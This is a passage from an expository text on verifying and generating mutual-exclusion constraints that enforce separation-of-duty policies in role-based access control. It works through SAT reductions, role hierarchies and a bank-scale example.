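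For larger k, the formula describes k−1 hypothetical people, each with a separate variable for every role. Finance¹ means "the first person is in Finance" and Finance² means "the second person is in Finance". Exclusions and hierarchy pairs apply to each person, so the formula includes those clauses once for each person. A permission can come from anyone in the group, so each permission still has one clause, which now lists every pairing of a person with a role that carries it.

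The department's three-person policy asks whether two people could hold all four permissions. The permission clauses are:

- order: Engineering¹ or Engineering² or Quality¹ or Quality²
- invoice: Accounting¹ or Accounting²
- goods: Warehouse¹ or Warehouse²
- payment: Finance¹ or Finance²

There are six roles, including Employee, and so 12 variables. The constraints amount to five pairwise exclusions, and the hierarchy has five pairs. The formula contains two copies of each and has 24 clauses in total. It has no solution, so this policy holds too. The department also has the order-and-payment policy, but an administrator can verify each policy separately.

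### Giving each permission its own role

The proof from 3-SAT depends on permissions that three roles share. An organisation could avoid this by assigning each permission to only one role, as the rules in Kuhn (1997) require for the privileges of a sensitive task. A policy about one person is then easy to verify. To violate it, a person would have to join a particular set of roles, so the administrator adds the roles these inherit and checks whether a constraint forbids the combination.

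For larger groups, unshared permissions are not enough. Li and colleagues proved that verifying pairwise exclusions against a four-person policy is coNP-complete even if every permission has its own role. The proof translates graph 3-colouring, which is the map-colouring problem except that any two countries may count as neighbours, even if no flat map could show them that way:

- Each country becomes a role with its own permission.
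- Each border becomes a pairwise exclusion.
- Each of the three colours becomes a person, who joins the roles for the countries of that colour.

If neighbouring countries always have different colours, the three people together hold every permission without breaking an exclusion. Conversely, any three people who do so give a valid colouring. If two of them share a role, that country can take either person's colour. The exclusions therefore enforce the four-person policy exactly when no three-colouring exists.

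Suppose Nevada and the five states that border it (Oregon, Idaho, Utah, Arizona and California) each have a role with its own permission, and the roles of neighbouring states exclude each other. Whoever holds the Nevada role cannot hold any of the others. The other five states form a ring around Nevada. Two people could share the ring's roles only by taking alternate states, which is impossible because five is odd, so those roles need three people. The Nevada role needs a fourth. The ten exclusions therefore enforce a four-person policy on the six permissions.

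The policy holds even though no four roles all exclude one another. Nevada excludes every other role, but among any three of its neighbours at least two do not border each other. Four mutually exclusive roles would certainly need four people, but an auditor who only looked for such a group would miss that this policy holds.

For a three-person policy, the same translation gives colouring with two colours, which is easy. One can start with any role and assign it to the first person, assign the roles it excludes to the second person, assign the roles those exclude to the first person, and so on, then repeat this for any roles not yet reached. If two mutually exclusive roles end up with the same person, no two people can hold all the roles, so the exclusions enforce the policy. Otherwise, the resulting assignment violates the policy because two people hold all the roles.

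The test detects an enforced three-person policy whenever the exclusions contain a ring with an odd number of roles. Warehouse, Accounting and Finance form a ring of three. The five states around Nevada form a ring of five, so they also need three people, even though no three of them all exclude one another.

### When verification is easy

The problem is easy with two colours because each decision determines the next. If a role cannot go to the first person, it must go to the second. With three colours, ruling out one person still leaves two. SAT has the same boundary between two and three literals per clause. In the clause "x or y", making x false forces y to be true, while "x or y or z" still leaves a choice.

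A formula whose clauses all have at most two literals is an instance of 2-SAT. To solve it, a computer picks a value for one variable and follows the forced consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, it tries the other value, and if that fails too, there is no solution. If the consequences end without a contradiction, the computer never needs to revisit those values. With a careful implementation, this takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

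Li and colleagues do not apply this to verification, but it follows from their encoding. Hierarchy pairs and pairwise exclusions always give clauses with two literals. A permission clause has one literal for each combination of a person and a role that carries the permission, so its length is

(k−1) × the number of roles that carry the permission.

If all the exclusions are pairwise, this makes verification a 2-SAT problem in two cases:

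- k = 2, and at most two roles carry each permission.
- k = 3, and only one role carries each permission.

The two hardness proofs start at length three. One uses three roles and one person, and the other uses one role and three people.

Only the roles that PA pairs with a permission count towards these limits. Even if fifty senior roles inherit the permission, its clause gets no longer, because the hierarchy clauses cover them. The purchasing department's order-and-payment policy falls under the first case, since two roles carry the order permission and one carries the payment permission.

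The exclusions do have to be pairwise. Suppose two roles carry each permission, but the constraints are of the looser kind that forbids holding all three of some roles. The permission clauses then have two plain variables and the exclusion clauses have three negated ones. This is monotone 3-2-SAT with true and false swapped, which is just as hard as the original. For policies about one person, the encoding therefore gives the following:

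| Roles that carry each permission | Pairwise exclusions only | Constraints on three roles also allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Fast | Fast |
| Two | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Three | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

An administrator who replaces strict exclusions with looser ones gives employees more freedom, but may lose the fast way of verifying the result.

Verification is also fast when the policy lists few permissions, however many roles carry them. Li and colleagues mention this in their 2004 paper, noting that their hardness proof needs the number of permissions to grow without limit. The method is to try every way of choosing a role for each permission and a person to hold it. For each choice, a computer adds the inherited roles and tests the constraints. If there are Nᵣ roles, there are at most

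((k−1) × Nᵣ)ⁿ

choices, which is polynomial in the number of roles for any fixed n. In a technical report from the same year, Li and colleagues use a similar enumeration for another purpose and give its worst-case time as O(Nᵣⁿ).

For the department's three-person policy, this leaves few choices to try. Two roles carry the order permission, and either of two people could hold each role, which makes four options. Each of the other three permissions has one role and two possible people, which makes two options. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 choices, and the constraints rule out all of them.

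The table method for the safety check scales better, because for any given n its running time is proportional to the number of users. Here, the running time grows with the number of roles raised to the power n. If ten roles carry each permission, a one-person policy with four permissions has 10,000 choices to test, and one with eight has 100 million.

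## A five-role hierarchy: exclusions that make a senior role unusable

Exclusion constraints can enforce a separation policy and still cause trouble, because a role hierarchy may turn them into a ban on a role that somebody needs to hold. Chen and Li show how this happens in an example with four permissions and five roles. The policy is

ssod⟨{p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄}, 2⟩,

so no one person may hold all four permissions.

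| Role | Own permissions | Junior roles | Everything a member holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r₁ | p₁ | none | p₁ |
| r₂ | p₂ | none | p₂ |
| r₃ | p₃, p₄ | none | p₃, p₄ |
| r₄ | p₃ | r₁, r₂ | p₁, p₂, p₃ |
| r₅ | p₄ | none | p₄ |

The role r₄ is senior to r₁ and r₂, as a supervisor's role might be senior to the roles of two kinds of clerk. Anyone who holds all four permissions must be in both r₁ and r₂, either directly or through r₄. The other two permissions can both come from r₃, or p₃ can come from r₄ and p₄ from r₅. A person can therefore violate the policy in two ways:

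- by being in r₁, r₂ and r₃
- by being in r₄ and r₅

A member of r₄ who joins r₃ also violates it in the first way, because r₄ brings membership of r₁ and r₂.

### Four sets of exclusions

Chen and Li compare four sets of constraints for this policy:

- C₁: smer⟨{r₁, r₂, r₃}, 3⟩ and smer⟨{r₁, r₂, r₄, r₅}, 4⟩
- C₂: smer⟨{r₃, r₄}, 2⟩ and smer⟨{r₁, r₂, r₅}, 3⟩
- C₃: smer⟨{r₁, r₃}, 2⟩ and smer⟨{r₂, r₅}, 2⟩
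- C₄: smer⟨{r₁, r₂}, 2⟩

The example is small enough to check every case. Since members of r₄ are always in r₁ and r₂, one person can have 20 combinations of roles, including no roles. Five of them give all four permissions, and the other 15 are safe.

| Set | Unsafe combinations it allows | Safe combinations it forbids | Can anyone join r₄? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C₁ | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | Yes |
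| C₂ | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 | Yes |
| C₃ | 0 of 5 | 5 of 15 | Yes |
| C₄ | 0 of 5 | 3 of 15 | No |

C₁ forbids exactly the unsafe combinations. Its second constraint, which forbids a user from holding all of r₁, r₂, r₄ and r₅, could be shortened to make r₄ and r₅ mutually exclusive, because every member of r₄ is already in r₁ and r₂. The shorter version also satisfies a rule in the 2001 proposal by Ferraiolo and colleagues that a role and its senior may not appear in the same exclusion.

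C₂ stops members of r₄ from joining r₃ or r₅, but it still lets one person hold all four permissions. An administrator can assign someone directly to r₁, r₂ and r₃, which does not make that person a member of r₄. The person then has one role from {r₃, r₄} and two from {r₁, r₂, r₅}, so neither constraint is broken. This gap is easy to miss if one assumes that r₄ is the only way to be in both r₁ and r₂. C₂ also forbids a harmless combination, r₁, r₂ and r₅ without r₄, which does not give p₃.

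C₃ enforces the policy, because anyone who violates it is in both r₁ and r₃ or in both r₂ and r₅. It is stricter than necessary, though. A person in r₁, r₃ and r₅ lacks p₂ and so is safe, but breaks the exclusion between r₁ and r₃. (Chen and Li's text names the pair as r₁ and r₂, which is a slip, since this person is not in r₂.)

C₄ also enforces the policy, since nobody can get both p₁ and p₂. It forbids fewer safe combinations than C₃, but one of the safe combinations it does forbid is membership of r₄ on its own. Every supervisor would automatically be in both clerks' roles, which C₄ prohibits, so nobody can be a supervisor.

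### A fast test for compatibility

C₄ is incompatible with the hierarchy because it prevents anyone from holding r₄. Any role senior to r₄ would also be unusable, because its members would inherit the forbidden membership in r₄.

Chen and Li proved that constraints are incompatible with the hierarchy exactly when one of them forbids holding t of its listed roles and some t of those roles share a common senior. A role counts as senior to itself here, so an exclusion between r₄ and r₁ would be incompatible with the hierarchy, just as C₄ is.

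The proof has two directions:

1. Suppose t of the listed roles share a senior role r. Any member of r is in all t of them and breaks the constraint, so nobody can be a member of r.
2. Suppose instead that nobody can be a member of some role r. Take an assignment with only one user, whose only assigned role is r. This must break some constraint, or r would be usable. The user's memberships are just r and its juniors, so at least t of the listed roles are among these, and r is their common senior.

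A computer can therefore check each role by listing it with its juniors and counting how many of them appear in each constraint. In the example, only r₄ has juniors, so only r₄ could fail. Its members also belong to r₁ and r₂. They hold two roles from the first constraint of C₁, which forbids three, and three from the second, which forbids four, so r₄ satisfies C₁. But they also hold two roles from C₄, which forbids two, so r₄ violates C₄.

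With 200 roles and 500 constraints, the test takes 100,000 counts. It is much easier than verification because it checks one role at a time and ignores permissions.

Kuhn had already proved in 1997 that two mutually exclusive roles cannot be senior and junior to each other and cannot have a common senior. An organisation with even one pairwise exclusion therefore cannot have a usable "root" role above all the others. Larger exclusions have the same effect, because a root role would be senior to every role on the list. Mutually exclusive roles can have a common junior, so all the working roles in the purchasing department can be senior to Employee.

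Gavrila and Barkley, in *Formal Specification for Role Based Access Control User/Role and Role/Role Relationship Management*, describe an administration tool that builds in the pairwise test. They developed it for the role-based model of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In their bank example, the teller and internal auditor roles exclude each other. The tool requires that senior roles inherit the exclusions of their junior roles, that exclusions be mutual, and that no role exclude itself. Together these rules prevent anyone from creating a role senior to both teller and internal auditor. The new role would inherit teller's exclusion of internal auditor. Since exclusions are mutual, internal auditor would then exclude the new role. The new role is senior to internal auditor, so it would inherit this exclusion and exclude itself.

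### An unusable role or a loophole

An administrator might try to make r₄ usable by not counting inherited roles. Members of r₄ would keep the permissions of r₁ and r₂ but would no longer count as members of them, so C₄ would allow r₄ to have members. Li, Byun and Bertino warn in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control* that people could then get around an exclusion by joining a senior role. In the example, someone in r₄ and r₅ would hold all four permissions without breaking C₄. Counting inherited roles is therefore safer, even though it can make a role unusable. The compatibility test detects an unusable role before anyone needs it, whereas the loophole might go unnoticed.

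Crampton (2003), in *On Permissions, Inheritance and Role Hierarchies*, suggests changing what senior roles inherit. Senior managers may not have the skills for junior work, so there may be no reason to give them every junior permission. In Crampton's model, some permissions still pass up the hierarchy, but others pass down it or stay with their own role. If p₁ and p₂ stayed with their own roles, a person who activated only r₄ would not get them. This could make exclusions within a single session more useful. But r₄ would still be unusable under C₄, because its members could still activate r₁ and r₂ and would still count as members of both.

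### Policies that exclusions can and cannot achieve

Some separation-of-duty policies cannot be enforced by any set of mutual exclusion constraints. Li and colleagues call a policy enforceable if at least one set of these constraints enforces it. To find out which policies are enforceable, they consider the strictest set, which makes every pair of roles mutually exclusive. Nobody can then hold two roles. Since a member of a senior role also belongs to its junior roles, only roles without juniors can have members.

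A policy is therefore unenforceable exactly when some k−1 roles without juniors together grant all of its permissions. In that case, k−1 people can take one of these roles each and together hold all the permissions. No exclusion can prevent this, because each person has only one role.

By this definition, a policy can be enforceable in ways that no organisation would accept. In the purchasing department, the only role without a junior is Employee, which carries none of the four purchasing permissions. Suppose an administrator gave all four to Finance. The three-person policy would still be enforceable, because the department could make Finance and Employee mutually exclusive. Every member of Finance is also an Employee, so this exclusion would satisfy the policy by leaving Finance with no members.

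Chen and Li therefore introduce a stronger requirement. A policy is implementable if some set of constraints enforces it and is compatible with the hierarchy. A policy meets this requirement unless some k−1 roles, at any level of the hierarchy, together have all the permissions, including inherited ones.

Half of the proof is the same as before. If there are k−1 such roles, compatible constraints allow each role to have at least one member, so k−1 people can take one role each and violate the policy.

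For the other half, suppose that no k−1 roles carry all the permissions. Take the strictest compatible set of constraints, which forbids every combination of roles that has no common senior. Each person's roles then have a common senior, which carries all the permissions that person holds. If k−1 people together held all the permissions, their k−1 senior roles would carry them all too, contradicting the assumption. The strictest set therefore enforces the policy.

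In the five-role example, the strictest set amounts to five pairwise exclusions: r₁–r₃, r₁–r₅, r₂–r₃, r₂–r₅ and r₃–r₅. A person may still hold r₁ and r₂ together, because r₄ is senior to both. The policy is implementable because no role has all four permissions. If an administrator also gave p₄ to r₄, the policy would no longer be implementable, because any member of r₄ could violate it alone. The only remedy would be to keep r₄ empty, as C₄ does.

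The payments office shows the same difference. Holiday Cover has no juniors and carries both permissions, so the policy there is unenforceable. Suppose Holiday Cover were instead senior to Initiator and Authoriser and inherited the permissions from them. The existing exclusion between those two roles would make the policy enforceable but not implementable, because nobody could use Holiday Cover.

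Deciding whether a policy is implementable is the safety check with roles in place of users. It tests whether some k−1 roles together carry every permission. The translation from set cover works as before, except that each radio mast becomes a role with one permission for each town it reaches. North and South together carry all six permissions, so no exclusions can guarantee that at least three people are needed.

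This makes the problem coNP-complete, and a list of k−1 roles is short evidence for a "no" answer. Li and colleagues proved the result for enforceable policies, and Chen and Li used the same reduction for implementable ones. The reduction has no hierarchy, so every set of exclusions is compatible and the two notions are equivalent. The cases where the safety check is fast are also fast here. For a policy about one person, an administrator only has to check once whether each role carries every permission.

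### When pairwise exclusions are not enough

The most restrictive set of constraints contains only pairwise exclusions, so an administrator who is allowed to leave roles unusable can enforce any enforceable policy with pairwise exclusions alone. Pairwise exclusions are not always enough when the exclusions must be compatible with the hierarchy.

Chen and Li show this with six roles. The roles r₁, r₂ and r₃ carry the permissions p₁, p₂ and p₃ respectively, and no one person may hold all three permissions. Every two of these roles share a senior:

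- r₄ is senior to r₂ and r₃.
- r₅ is senior to r₁ and r₃.
- r₆ is senior to r₁ and r₂.

Making r₁ and r₂ mutually exclusive would leave r₆ without any possible member, and the other two pairs would do the same to r₄ and r₅. An administrator could safely exclude some pairs that involve senior roles, such as r₄ and r₅. But a person can join r₁, r₂ and r₃ directly without being in any senior role, and those exclusions would not apply. The only solution is a constraint on all three roles:

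smer⟨{r₁, r₂, r₃}, 3⟩.

This constraint is compatible with the hierarchy because no role is senior to all three roles. It enforces the policy because a person needs all three roles to get all three permissions.

Gavrila and Barkley's tool records exclusions only as pairs, so an administrator using it could not implement this policy without changing the roles or the hierarchy. The American standard allows constraints on larger groups of roles, which is enough here. If the policy required three people, no constraint of any size would be enough, because one person with r₄ and another with r₅ would together hold all three permissions.

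The same construction works for any number of junior roles t greater than two. Each junior role carries a different permission, and for each one there is a senior role above the other t − 1 junior roles. With t = 4, there are four junior roles and four senior ones, each senior to three of the juniors. Under the policy, no one person may hold all t permissions.

A person who joins all t junior roles directly violates the policy, so some constraint must forbid that combination. If holding fewer than t roles is enough to break the constraint, then some group of fewer than t junior roles breaks it. Any such group has a common senior role, so the constraint is incompatible with the hierarchy. The administrator therefore needs a constraint that forbids holding t roles. Forbidding anyone to hold all t junior roles is compatible with the hierarchy and enforces the policy.

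So for every t above two, there are policies that an organisation can implement with constraints that forbid holding t roles together, but not with constraints on fewer roles. Without a hierarchy, the only advantage of constraints on more roles is precision. An exclusion between r₁ and r₂ would still enforce the policy about three permissions, but it would needlessly stop people from holding both roles. With the six-role hierarchy, the same exclusion would make r₆ unusable.

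### What a hierarchy adds to verification

Verification is coNP-complete with or without a hierarchy, but a hierarchy can make it harder in practice by ruling out the exclusions that are easiest to verify. To keep a senior role usable, an administrator may have to replace pairwise exclusions with constraints on three roles. The fast method for verifying policies about one person when two roles carry each permission then no longer applies. The six-role example avoids this difficulty because only one role carries each permission. Anyone who holds all three permissions must be in r₁, r₂ and r₃, so there is only one combination to check.

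## A constraint generator: deriving exclusions from the policy

An administrator can avoid having to verify exclusion constraints by deriving them from the separation policy with a method that guarantees they enforce it. Li and colleagues consider this more promising than verifying hand-written constraints or checking users' permissions directly, provided the derivation is efficient. Their method first translates the policy from permissions into roles, then finds exclusions that enforce the translated policy.

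### From permissions to roles

Li and colleagues write the translated policy as a list of role-level requirements, each of the form

rssod⟨{r₁, …, rₙ}, k⟩,

which means that no k−1 users together may be members of all n roles. To derive these requirements, a computer lists every minimal set of roles that together carry all the permissions in the policy. A set is minimal if removing any role from it would lose a permission. Each set becomes one requirement, with the same k as the policy.

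In the purchasing department, the order permission can come from Engineering or Quality, so each policy gives two requirements:

- rssod⟨{Engineering, Warehouse, Accounting, Finance}, 3⟩
- rssod⟨{Quality, Warehouse, Accounting, Finance}, 3⟩
- rssod⟨{Engineering, Finance}, 2⟩
- rssod⟨{Quality, Finance}, 2⟩

An assignment satisfies all four requirements exactly when it satisfies both policies.

The five-role hierarchy has two minimal sets, {r₁, r₂, r₃} and {r₁, r₂, r₄, r₅}. These are the roles in the two constraints of C₁, the constraint set that forbids exactly the unsafe combinations.

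The list of requirements can be empty for two reasons. If one of the permissions belongs to no role, nobody can complete the task and the policy holds automatically. The list is also empty if fewer than k roles carry all the permissions, but then no compatible exclusions can enforce the policy. A tool that uses this method should show the administrator which case applies.

A larger problem is that the list can be enormous. In the earlier example with 20 permissions and three separate roles for each, each of the roughly 3.5 billion ways to choose one role per permission becomes a requirement. A program that lists these combinations can't skip any. Verification has to rule out the same combinations, but a SAT solver can often eliminate many of them at once.

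An administrator can avoid the long list by accepting stricter rules. If the policy limits what one person can hold, nine pairwise exclusions that prevent anyone from holding both p₁ and p₂ are enough to enforce it. But they also forbid many harmless combinations, since the policy only forbids holding all 20 permissions.

### Precise and minimal enforcement

Li and colleagues say that constraints precisely enforce a requirement if they enforce it and allow every safe assignment in which each listed role has at least one member. The definition requires members because an empty role can make an assignment look safer than it is. Suppose the policy requires at least three people to cover r₁, r₂ and r₃. If one person holds r₁ and r₂ and nobody holds r₃, no two people cover all three roles, but two will be enough once somebody else joins r₃. A constraint that forbids this assignment shouldn't count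 as too strict.

Precise enforcement is possible in two cases:

- For k = 2, the constraint smer⟨{r₁, …, rₙ}, n⟩ forbids anyone to hold all n roles, which is exactly what the requirement says.
- For k = n, the constraint smer⟨{r₁, …, rₙ}, 2⟩ forbids anyone to hold two of the roles. If somebody did, and every other role had a member, n−1 people would cover all n roles.

Li and colleagues proved that no set of constraints is precise when k lies strictly between 2 and n. The purchasing department shows why. Three people must be needed to cover Engineering, Warehouse, Accounting and Finance, and both of these assignments are safe:

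- Alice holds Warehouse and Finance, Bob holds Accounting and Carl holds Engineering.
- Alice holds Warehouse, Carl holds Engineering and Accounting, and Erin holds Finance.

Precise constraints would have to allow Alice to hold Warehouse and Finance, and allow Carl to hold Engineering and Accounting. But exclusion constraints check one person at a time, so they would also allow both assignments at once. Alice and Carl would then cover all four roles between them.

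The argument extends to other values of k and n. If one person holds n−k+1 of the roles and k−1 others hold one each of the rest, covering all the roles takes k people, so the assignment is safe. Precise constraints would therefore have to let anyone hold any n−k+1 of the roles. But then k−1 people could hold up to

(k−1)(n−k+1)

roles between them. This is n−1 when k = 2 or k = n, which is one too few to cover the roles. For every k in between, it is at least n.

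When precise enforcement is impossible, an administrator can at best achieve minimal enforcement. A set of constraints is minimal if it enforces the requirement and no less restrictive set does. One set is less restrictive than another if it allows every assignment the other allows and at least one more.

### The SMER-Gen rule

Li and colleagues give a rule called SMER-Gen that lists every single constraint that is minimal for a requirement. For k = 2 there is only one, which forbids holding all n roles. For k ≥ 3, the constraints are

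smer⟨R′, j⟩, where R′ is any set of (k−1)(j−1) + 1 of the n roles,

and j is any whole number from 2 to ⌊(n−1)/(k−1)⌋ + 1. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

R′ contains (k−1)(j−1)+1 roles. Nobody may hold j of them, so each person can hold at most j−1, and k−1 people can hold at most (k−1)(j−1) between them. Covering R′ therefore takes at least k people. If R′ had one role fewer, k−1 people could cover it, and if it had one more, the constraint would be stricter than necessary.

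For five roles and three people, k−1 is 2 and j can be 2 or 3:

| j | Roles in R′ | Rule | Alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Any 3 of the 5 | Nobody may hold two of these three | 10 |
| 3 | All 5 | Nobody may hold three of the five | 1 |

Any one of the 11 constraints is enough by itself, but they forbid different combinations of roles. A constraint on r₁, r₂ and r₃ with j = 2 forbids someone from holding both r₁ and r₂, but lets them hold r₁, r₄ and r₅. The constraint on all five roles allows the first combination and forbids the second.

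With 20 roles and three people, j runs from 2 to 10, and R′ can have 3, 5, 7 or any other odd number of roles up to 19. Half of the 2²⁰ sets of roles have an odd size, and 20 of those contain only one role, so the number of alternatives is

2¹⁹ − 20 = 524,268.

The administrator can easily write one valid constraint by making any three of the 20 roles mutually exclusive, which leaves the other 17 unrestricted. At the other extreme, a constraint on 19 roles lets everyone hold up to nine of them. Li and colleagues leave the choice of constraint to the administrator.

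The choice can decide whether a department has to hire someone. The purchasing department's hand-written constraint on Warehouse, Accounting and Finance is one of four that SMER-Gen gives for the requirement with Engineering. It lets an engineer who places an order also record the invoice, but it stops Alice from working in both Warehouse and Finance. The department could instead use

smer⟨{Engineering, Accounting, Finance}, 2⟩

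smer⟨{Quality, Accounting, Finance}, 2⟩.

These two constraints enforce both purchasing policies and leave Warehouse unrestricted. Alice can keep both her roles, with Bob in Accounting and Carl in Engineering, and the department needs no new staff. However, nobody who can order goods may record invoices.

Choosing constraints that keep staffing low is hard. *Impact of Multiple t-t SMER Constraints on Minimum User Requirement in RBAC* (2014) proves that finding the minimum number of users needed under several exclusion constraints is NP-complete. If all the exclusions are pairwise, filling every role with as few people as possible is the graph-colouring problem from the Nevada example.

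### Loosening strict constraints

Chen and Li set out to remove two limitations of SMER-Gen. It considers only one constraint at a time, although a set of several weaker constraints may also be minimal. It also ignores the role hierarchy, so the constraints it generates may not be compatible with that hierarchy.

Chen and Li's first algorithm starts with the strictest compatible set of constraints. If that set fails to enforce the policy, no compatible set can. Otherwise the algorithm removes constraints or weakens them by adding roles. For example, it might replace a ban on holding r₁ and r₂ together with a ban on holding r₁, r₂ and r₃ together. It stops when any further loosening would let someone violate the policy. It finds every minimal set by trying every way of loosening the constraints. An administrator can also start it from existing constraints that work but seem too strict.

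In the five-role hierarchy, the algorithm would start with the five pairwise exclusions and end with C₁. C₁ is the only minimal set because it allows every safe combination.

Chen and Li print their tool's output for a policy that requires three people to cover four roles, where each role has its own permission and there is no role hierarchy. The tool finds eight minimal sets of constraints. Four make three of the roles mutually exclusive, as SMER-Gen would. In each of the other four, one role excludes each of the other three, and nobody may hold all of those three together.

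The number eight has a simple explanation. Two people could split the four roles evenly in three ways:

- r₁ and r₂ for one person, r₃ and r₄ for the other
- r₁ and r₃ for one person, r₂ and r₄ for the other
- r₁ and r₄ for one person, r₂ and r₃ for the other

The constraints must forbid at least one pair in each split, and picking one pair from each gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 choices. If the three forbidden pairs all share a role, one person could still hold the other three roles, so the set needs a further constraint to prevent that.

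The purchasing department can benefit from these larger sets. Its hand-written constraints already make Finance exclude all the other working roles. They also make Warehouse and Accounting exclude each other, but this is stricter than necessary. The department could replace that exclusion with

smer⟨{Engineering, Warehouse, Accounting}, 3⟩

smer⟨{Quality, Warehouse, Accounting}, 3⟩.

One person could now check deliveries and record invoices, as long as that person could not also order goods. A purchase would still need three people, because the person who authorises the payment can do nothing else and no single colleague can do the other three steps. SMER-Gen misses this solution because it lists only constraints that enforce a requirement by themselves, and here several weaker constraints enforce it together.

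### Repairing constraints that fail

The second algorithm is for an administrator who already has some constraints and wants to add just enough to enforce the policy. It repeats three steps:

1. Look for an assignment that obeys the constraints but violates the policy. If there is none, stop.
2. Choose one of the people who together violate the policy.
3. Add a constraint that forbids anyone to hold all of that person's roles.

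If the chosen person's roles have a common senior role, the new constraint would make that role unusable, so the algorithm has to choose someone else. Chen and Li note that a suitable person always exists if the policy is implementable. One version tries every choice, and another prompts the administrator to choose.

Take C₂, the set for the five-role hierarchy that failed to enforce its policy:

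smer⟨{r₃, r₄}, 2⟩ and smer⟨{r₁, r₂, r₅}, 3⟩.

The only unsafe combination it allows is r₁, r₂ and r₃. The algorithm would add smer⟨{r₁, r₂, r₃}, 3⟩ and stop, because the constraints would then enforce the policy. They would still be too strict, because C₂ forbids the harmless combination of r₁, r₂ and r₅, and adding a constraint cannot allow it. The administrator could loosen the result with the first algorithm.

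Adding the new constraint also makes the exclusion between r₃ and r₄ redundant, since anyone in both roles is also in r₁ and r₂. Chen and Li give a fast test for comparing two constraints that each forbid holding all of their listed roles. The tool expands each list by adding every role junior to those on it. If one expanded list contains the other, the constraint with the shorter expanded list is stricter, and the tool can drop the other constraint.

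Checking whether constraints enforce the policy is much harder than comparing constraints, and both algorithms have to do it repeatedly. Chen and Li's tool translates each check into a SAT formula and passes it to MiniSAT, an open-source solver. The tool has already verified the finished constraints, probably many times, so the administrator no longer has to.

Chen and Li give results for two examples but no running times. The second example has seven roles and a hierarchy, and it also produces eight minimal sets, each with three to seven constraints. Misprints in its permissions and hierarchy make these results hard to check. Neither example shows how the tool would perform with dozens of roles, and listing every minimal set soon becomes impractical as the number of roles grows. For 20 roles without a hierarchy and a requirement of three people, each of SMER-Gen's 524,268 constraints is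 a minimal set by itself, so the first algorithm would have to output at least that many sets.

### Designing roles that exclusions can separate

Sometimes an organisation can choose the roles as well as the exclusions. Role mining computes a set of roles from the permissions that people already have, typically when an organisation first adopts role-based access control. Blundo, Cimato and Siniscalchi (2020), in *Managing Constraints in Role Based Access Control*, write the problem as

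UPA = UA ⊗ PA.

UPA is a table of which users have which permissions. The task is to find role memberships UA and role permissions PA that reproduce it exactly, usually with as few roles as possible. This is written UA ⊗ PA = UPA, where ⊗ means that a user has a permission if at least one of the user's roles includes it. Deciding whether a given number of roles is enough is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a number of roles within a fixed multiple of the minimum.

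An exact solution leaves everyone's permissions unchanged, so it cannot fix an existing violation. It does affect whether exclusions can enforce the policy in future. In the purchasing department, Alice originally held goods and payment, Bob held order and invoice, and Carl held order. Three roles are the minimum, and there are two ways to choose them:

| Roles for Alice, Bob and Carl's permissions | Can exclusions require three people? |
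| --- | --- |
| {goods, payment}, {order, invoice}, {order} | No |
| {goods, payment}, {invoice}, {order} | Yes |

With the roles in the top row, one person can hold {goods, payment} and another {order, invoice}, and together they can complete a purchase. No exclusion can stop them because each has only one role. With the roles in the bottom row, the department can make all three roles mutually exclusive, although Bob must then give up one of his. Both solutions have the same number of roles, so the mining method has to take the separation policy into account to tell them apart.

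Uzun, Atluri and colleagues do this by adding negative assignments to the roles. Blundo and colleagues explain that if a role has a negative permission, its members can never exercise that permission, even if another role grants it. If Finance had a negative order permission, Bob could join Finance while he was still in Quality, but he would lose the ability to order goods. An exclusion would stop him from joining. Uzun and colleagues note that negative assignments can also reduce the number of roles needed to reproduce the original permissions.

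Anderer (2023) instead treats compliance with rules as one of several objectives for role mining in business software, along with others such as licence costs. This suits organisations that have to balance many demands, but such a search may trade some compliance for lower costs, so an administrator who needs a guarantee should still verify the result.

Much of the experimental work on constrained role mining deals with numerical limits rather than separation of duty. Blundo and colleagues tested their methods on real data sets with limits on, for example, how many permissions a role may carry or how many roles a user may hold. Blundo and Cimato mention separation constraints in *A bag of words model for efficient discovery of roles*, but they too design and test their methods for numerical limits.

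Both papers consider one limit that could still help with separation of duty, a cap on how many roles may carry the same permission. If an organisation sets this cap at two and uses only pairwise exclusions, it can verify any policy about one person quickly, because the problem becomes 2-SAT. It may need more roles, however, and finding the smallest set of roles under such a cap is also NP-hard.

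## A bank with 40,000 users and 1,300 roles: the checks at real sizes

The purchasing department had three employees and six roles, so it was possible to check its policies by hand. For a more realistic size, Li and colleagues cite Schaad and colleagues' 2001 case study of a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. The number of roles is about 3.25% of the number of users, which fits an estimate of 3–4% from a workshop in 2000.

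The naive safety check tries every group of k−1 users. The table shows how many such groups the bank has and how long a computer that tests a million groups a second would take to check them. The last column counts only the groups that include one particular person, because the computer can skip the others if the system was safe before that person gained a role.

| k | Groups in the whole bank | Time | Groups after one person gains a role |
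| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds | 1 |
| 3 | 799,980,000 | 13 minutes | 39,999 |
| 4 | about 10¹³ | 4 months | 799,940,001 |
| 5 | about 10¹⁷ | 3,400 years | about 10¹³ |

If every employee gained one role a year, the bank would have about 160 changes each working day. Checking a day's changes would take about six seconds for a three-person policy and about 35 hours for a four-person policy. With the four-person policy, the computer would fall further and further behind.

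The bank can avoid most of this work if the task needs few permissions. If it needs four, a computer can drop any user whose relevant permissions are all held by another remaining user, which leaves at most six people. Checking a four-person policy then means trying at most 20 groups of three instead of about ten trillion.

Real tasks can be longer. Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016), in *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, mention a process for granting loans that has 13 steps and five roles. If each step needs its own permission, as many as 1,716 people could remain after the computer drops the others. The table method from the purchasing department then needs one update per person for each of the 8,192 subsets of the permissions. At a million updates a second, the worst cases are:

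| Permissions | People who may remain | Updates | Time for any k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 96 | under a millisecond |
| 13 | 1,716 | 14 million | 14 seconds |
| 20 | 40,000 | 42 billion | 12 hours |
| 30 | 40,000 | 43 trillion | 16 months |

A real bank would probably do better than this, because people with the same job tend to have the same permissions. The length of the task therefore matters much more for the safety check than the 40,000 users do.

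### Three ways to enforce a policy

Li and colleagues compare three approaches the bank could take: checking its users' permissions directly, writing exclusion constraints and verifying them, or generating constraints from the policy. They differ in how often the bank has to do the slow step and in what makes that step slow.

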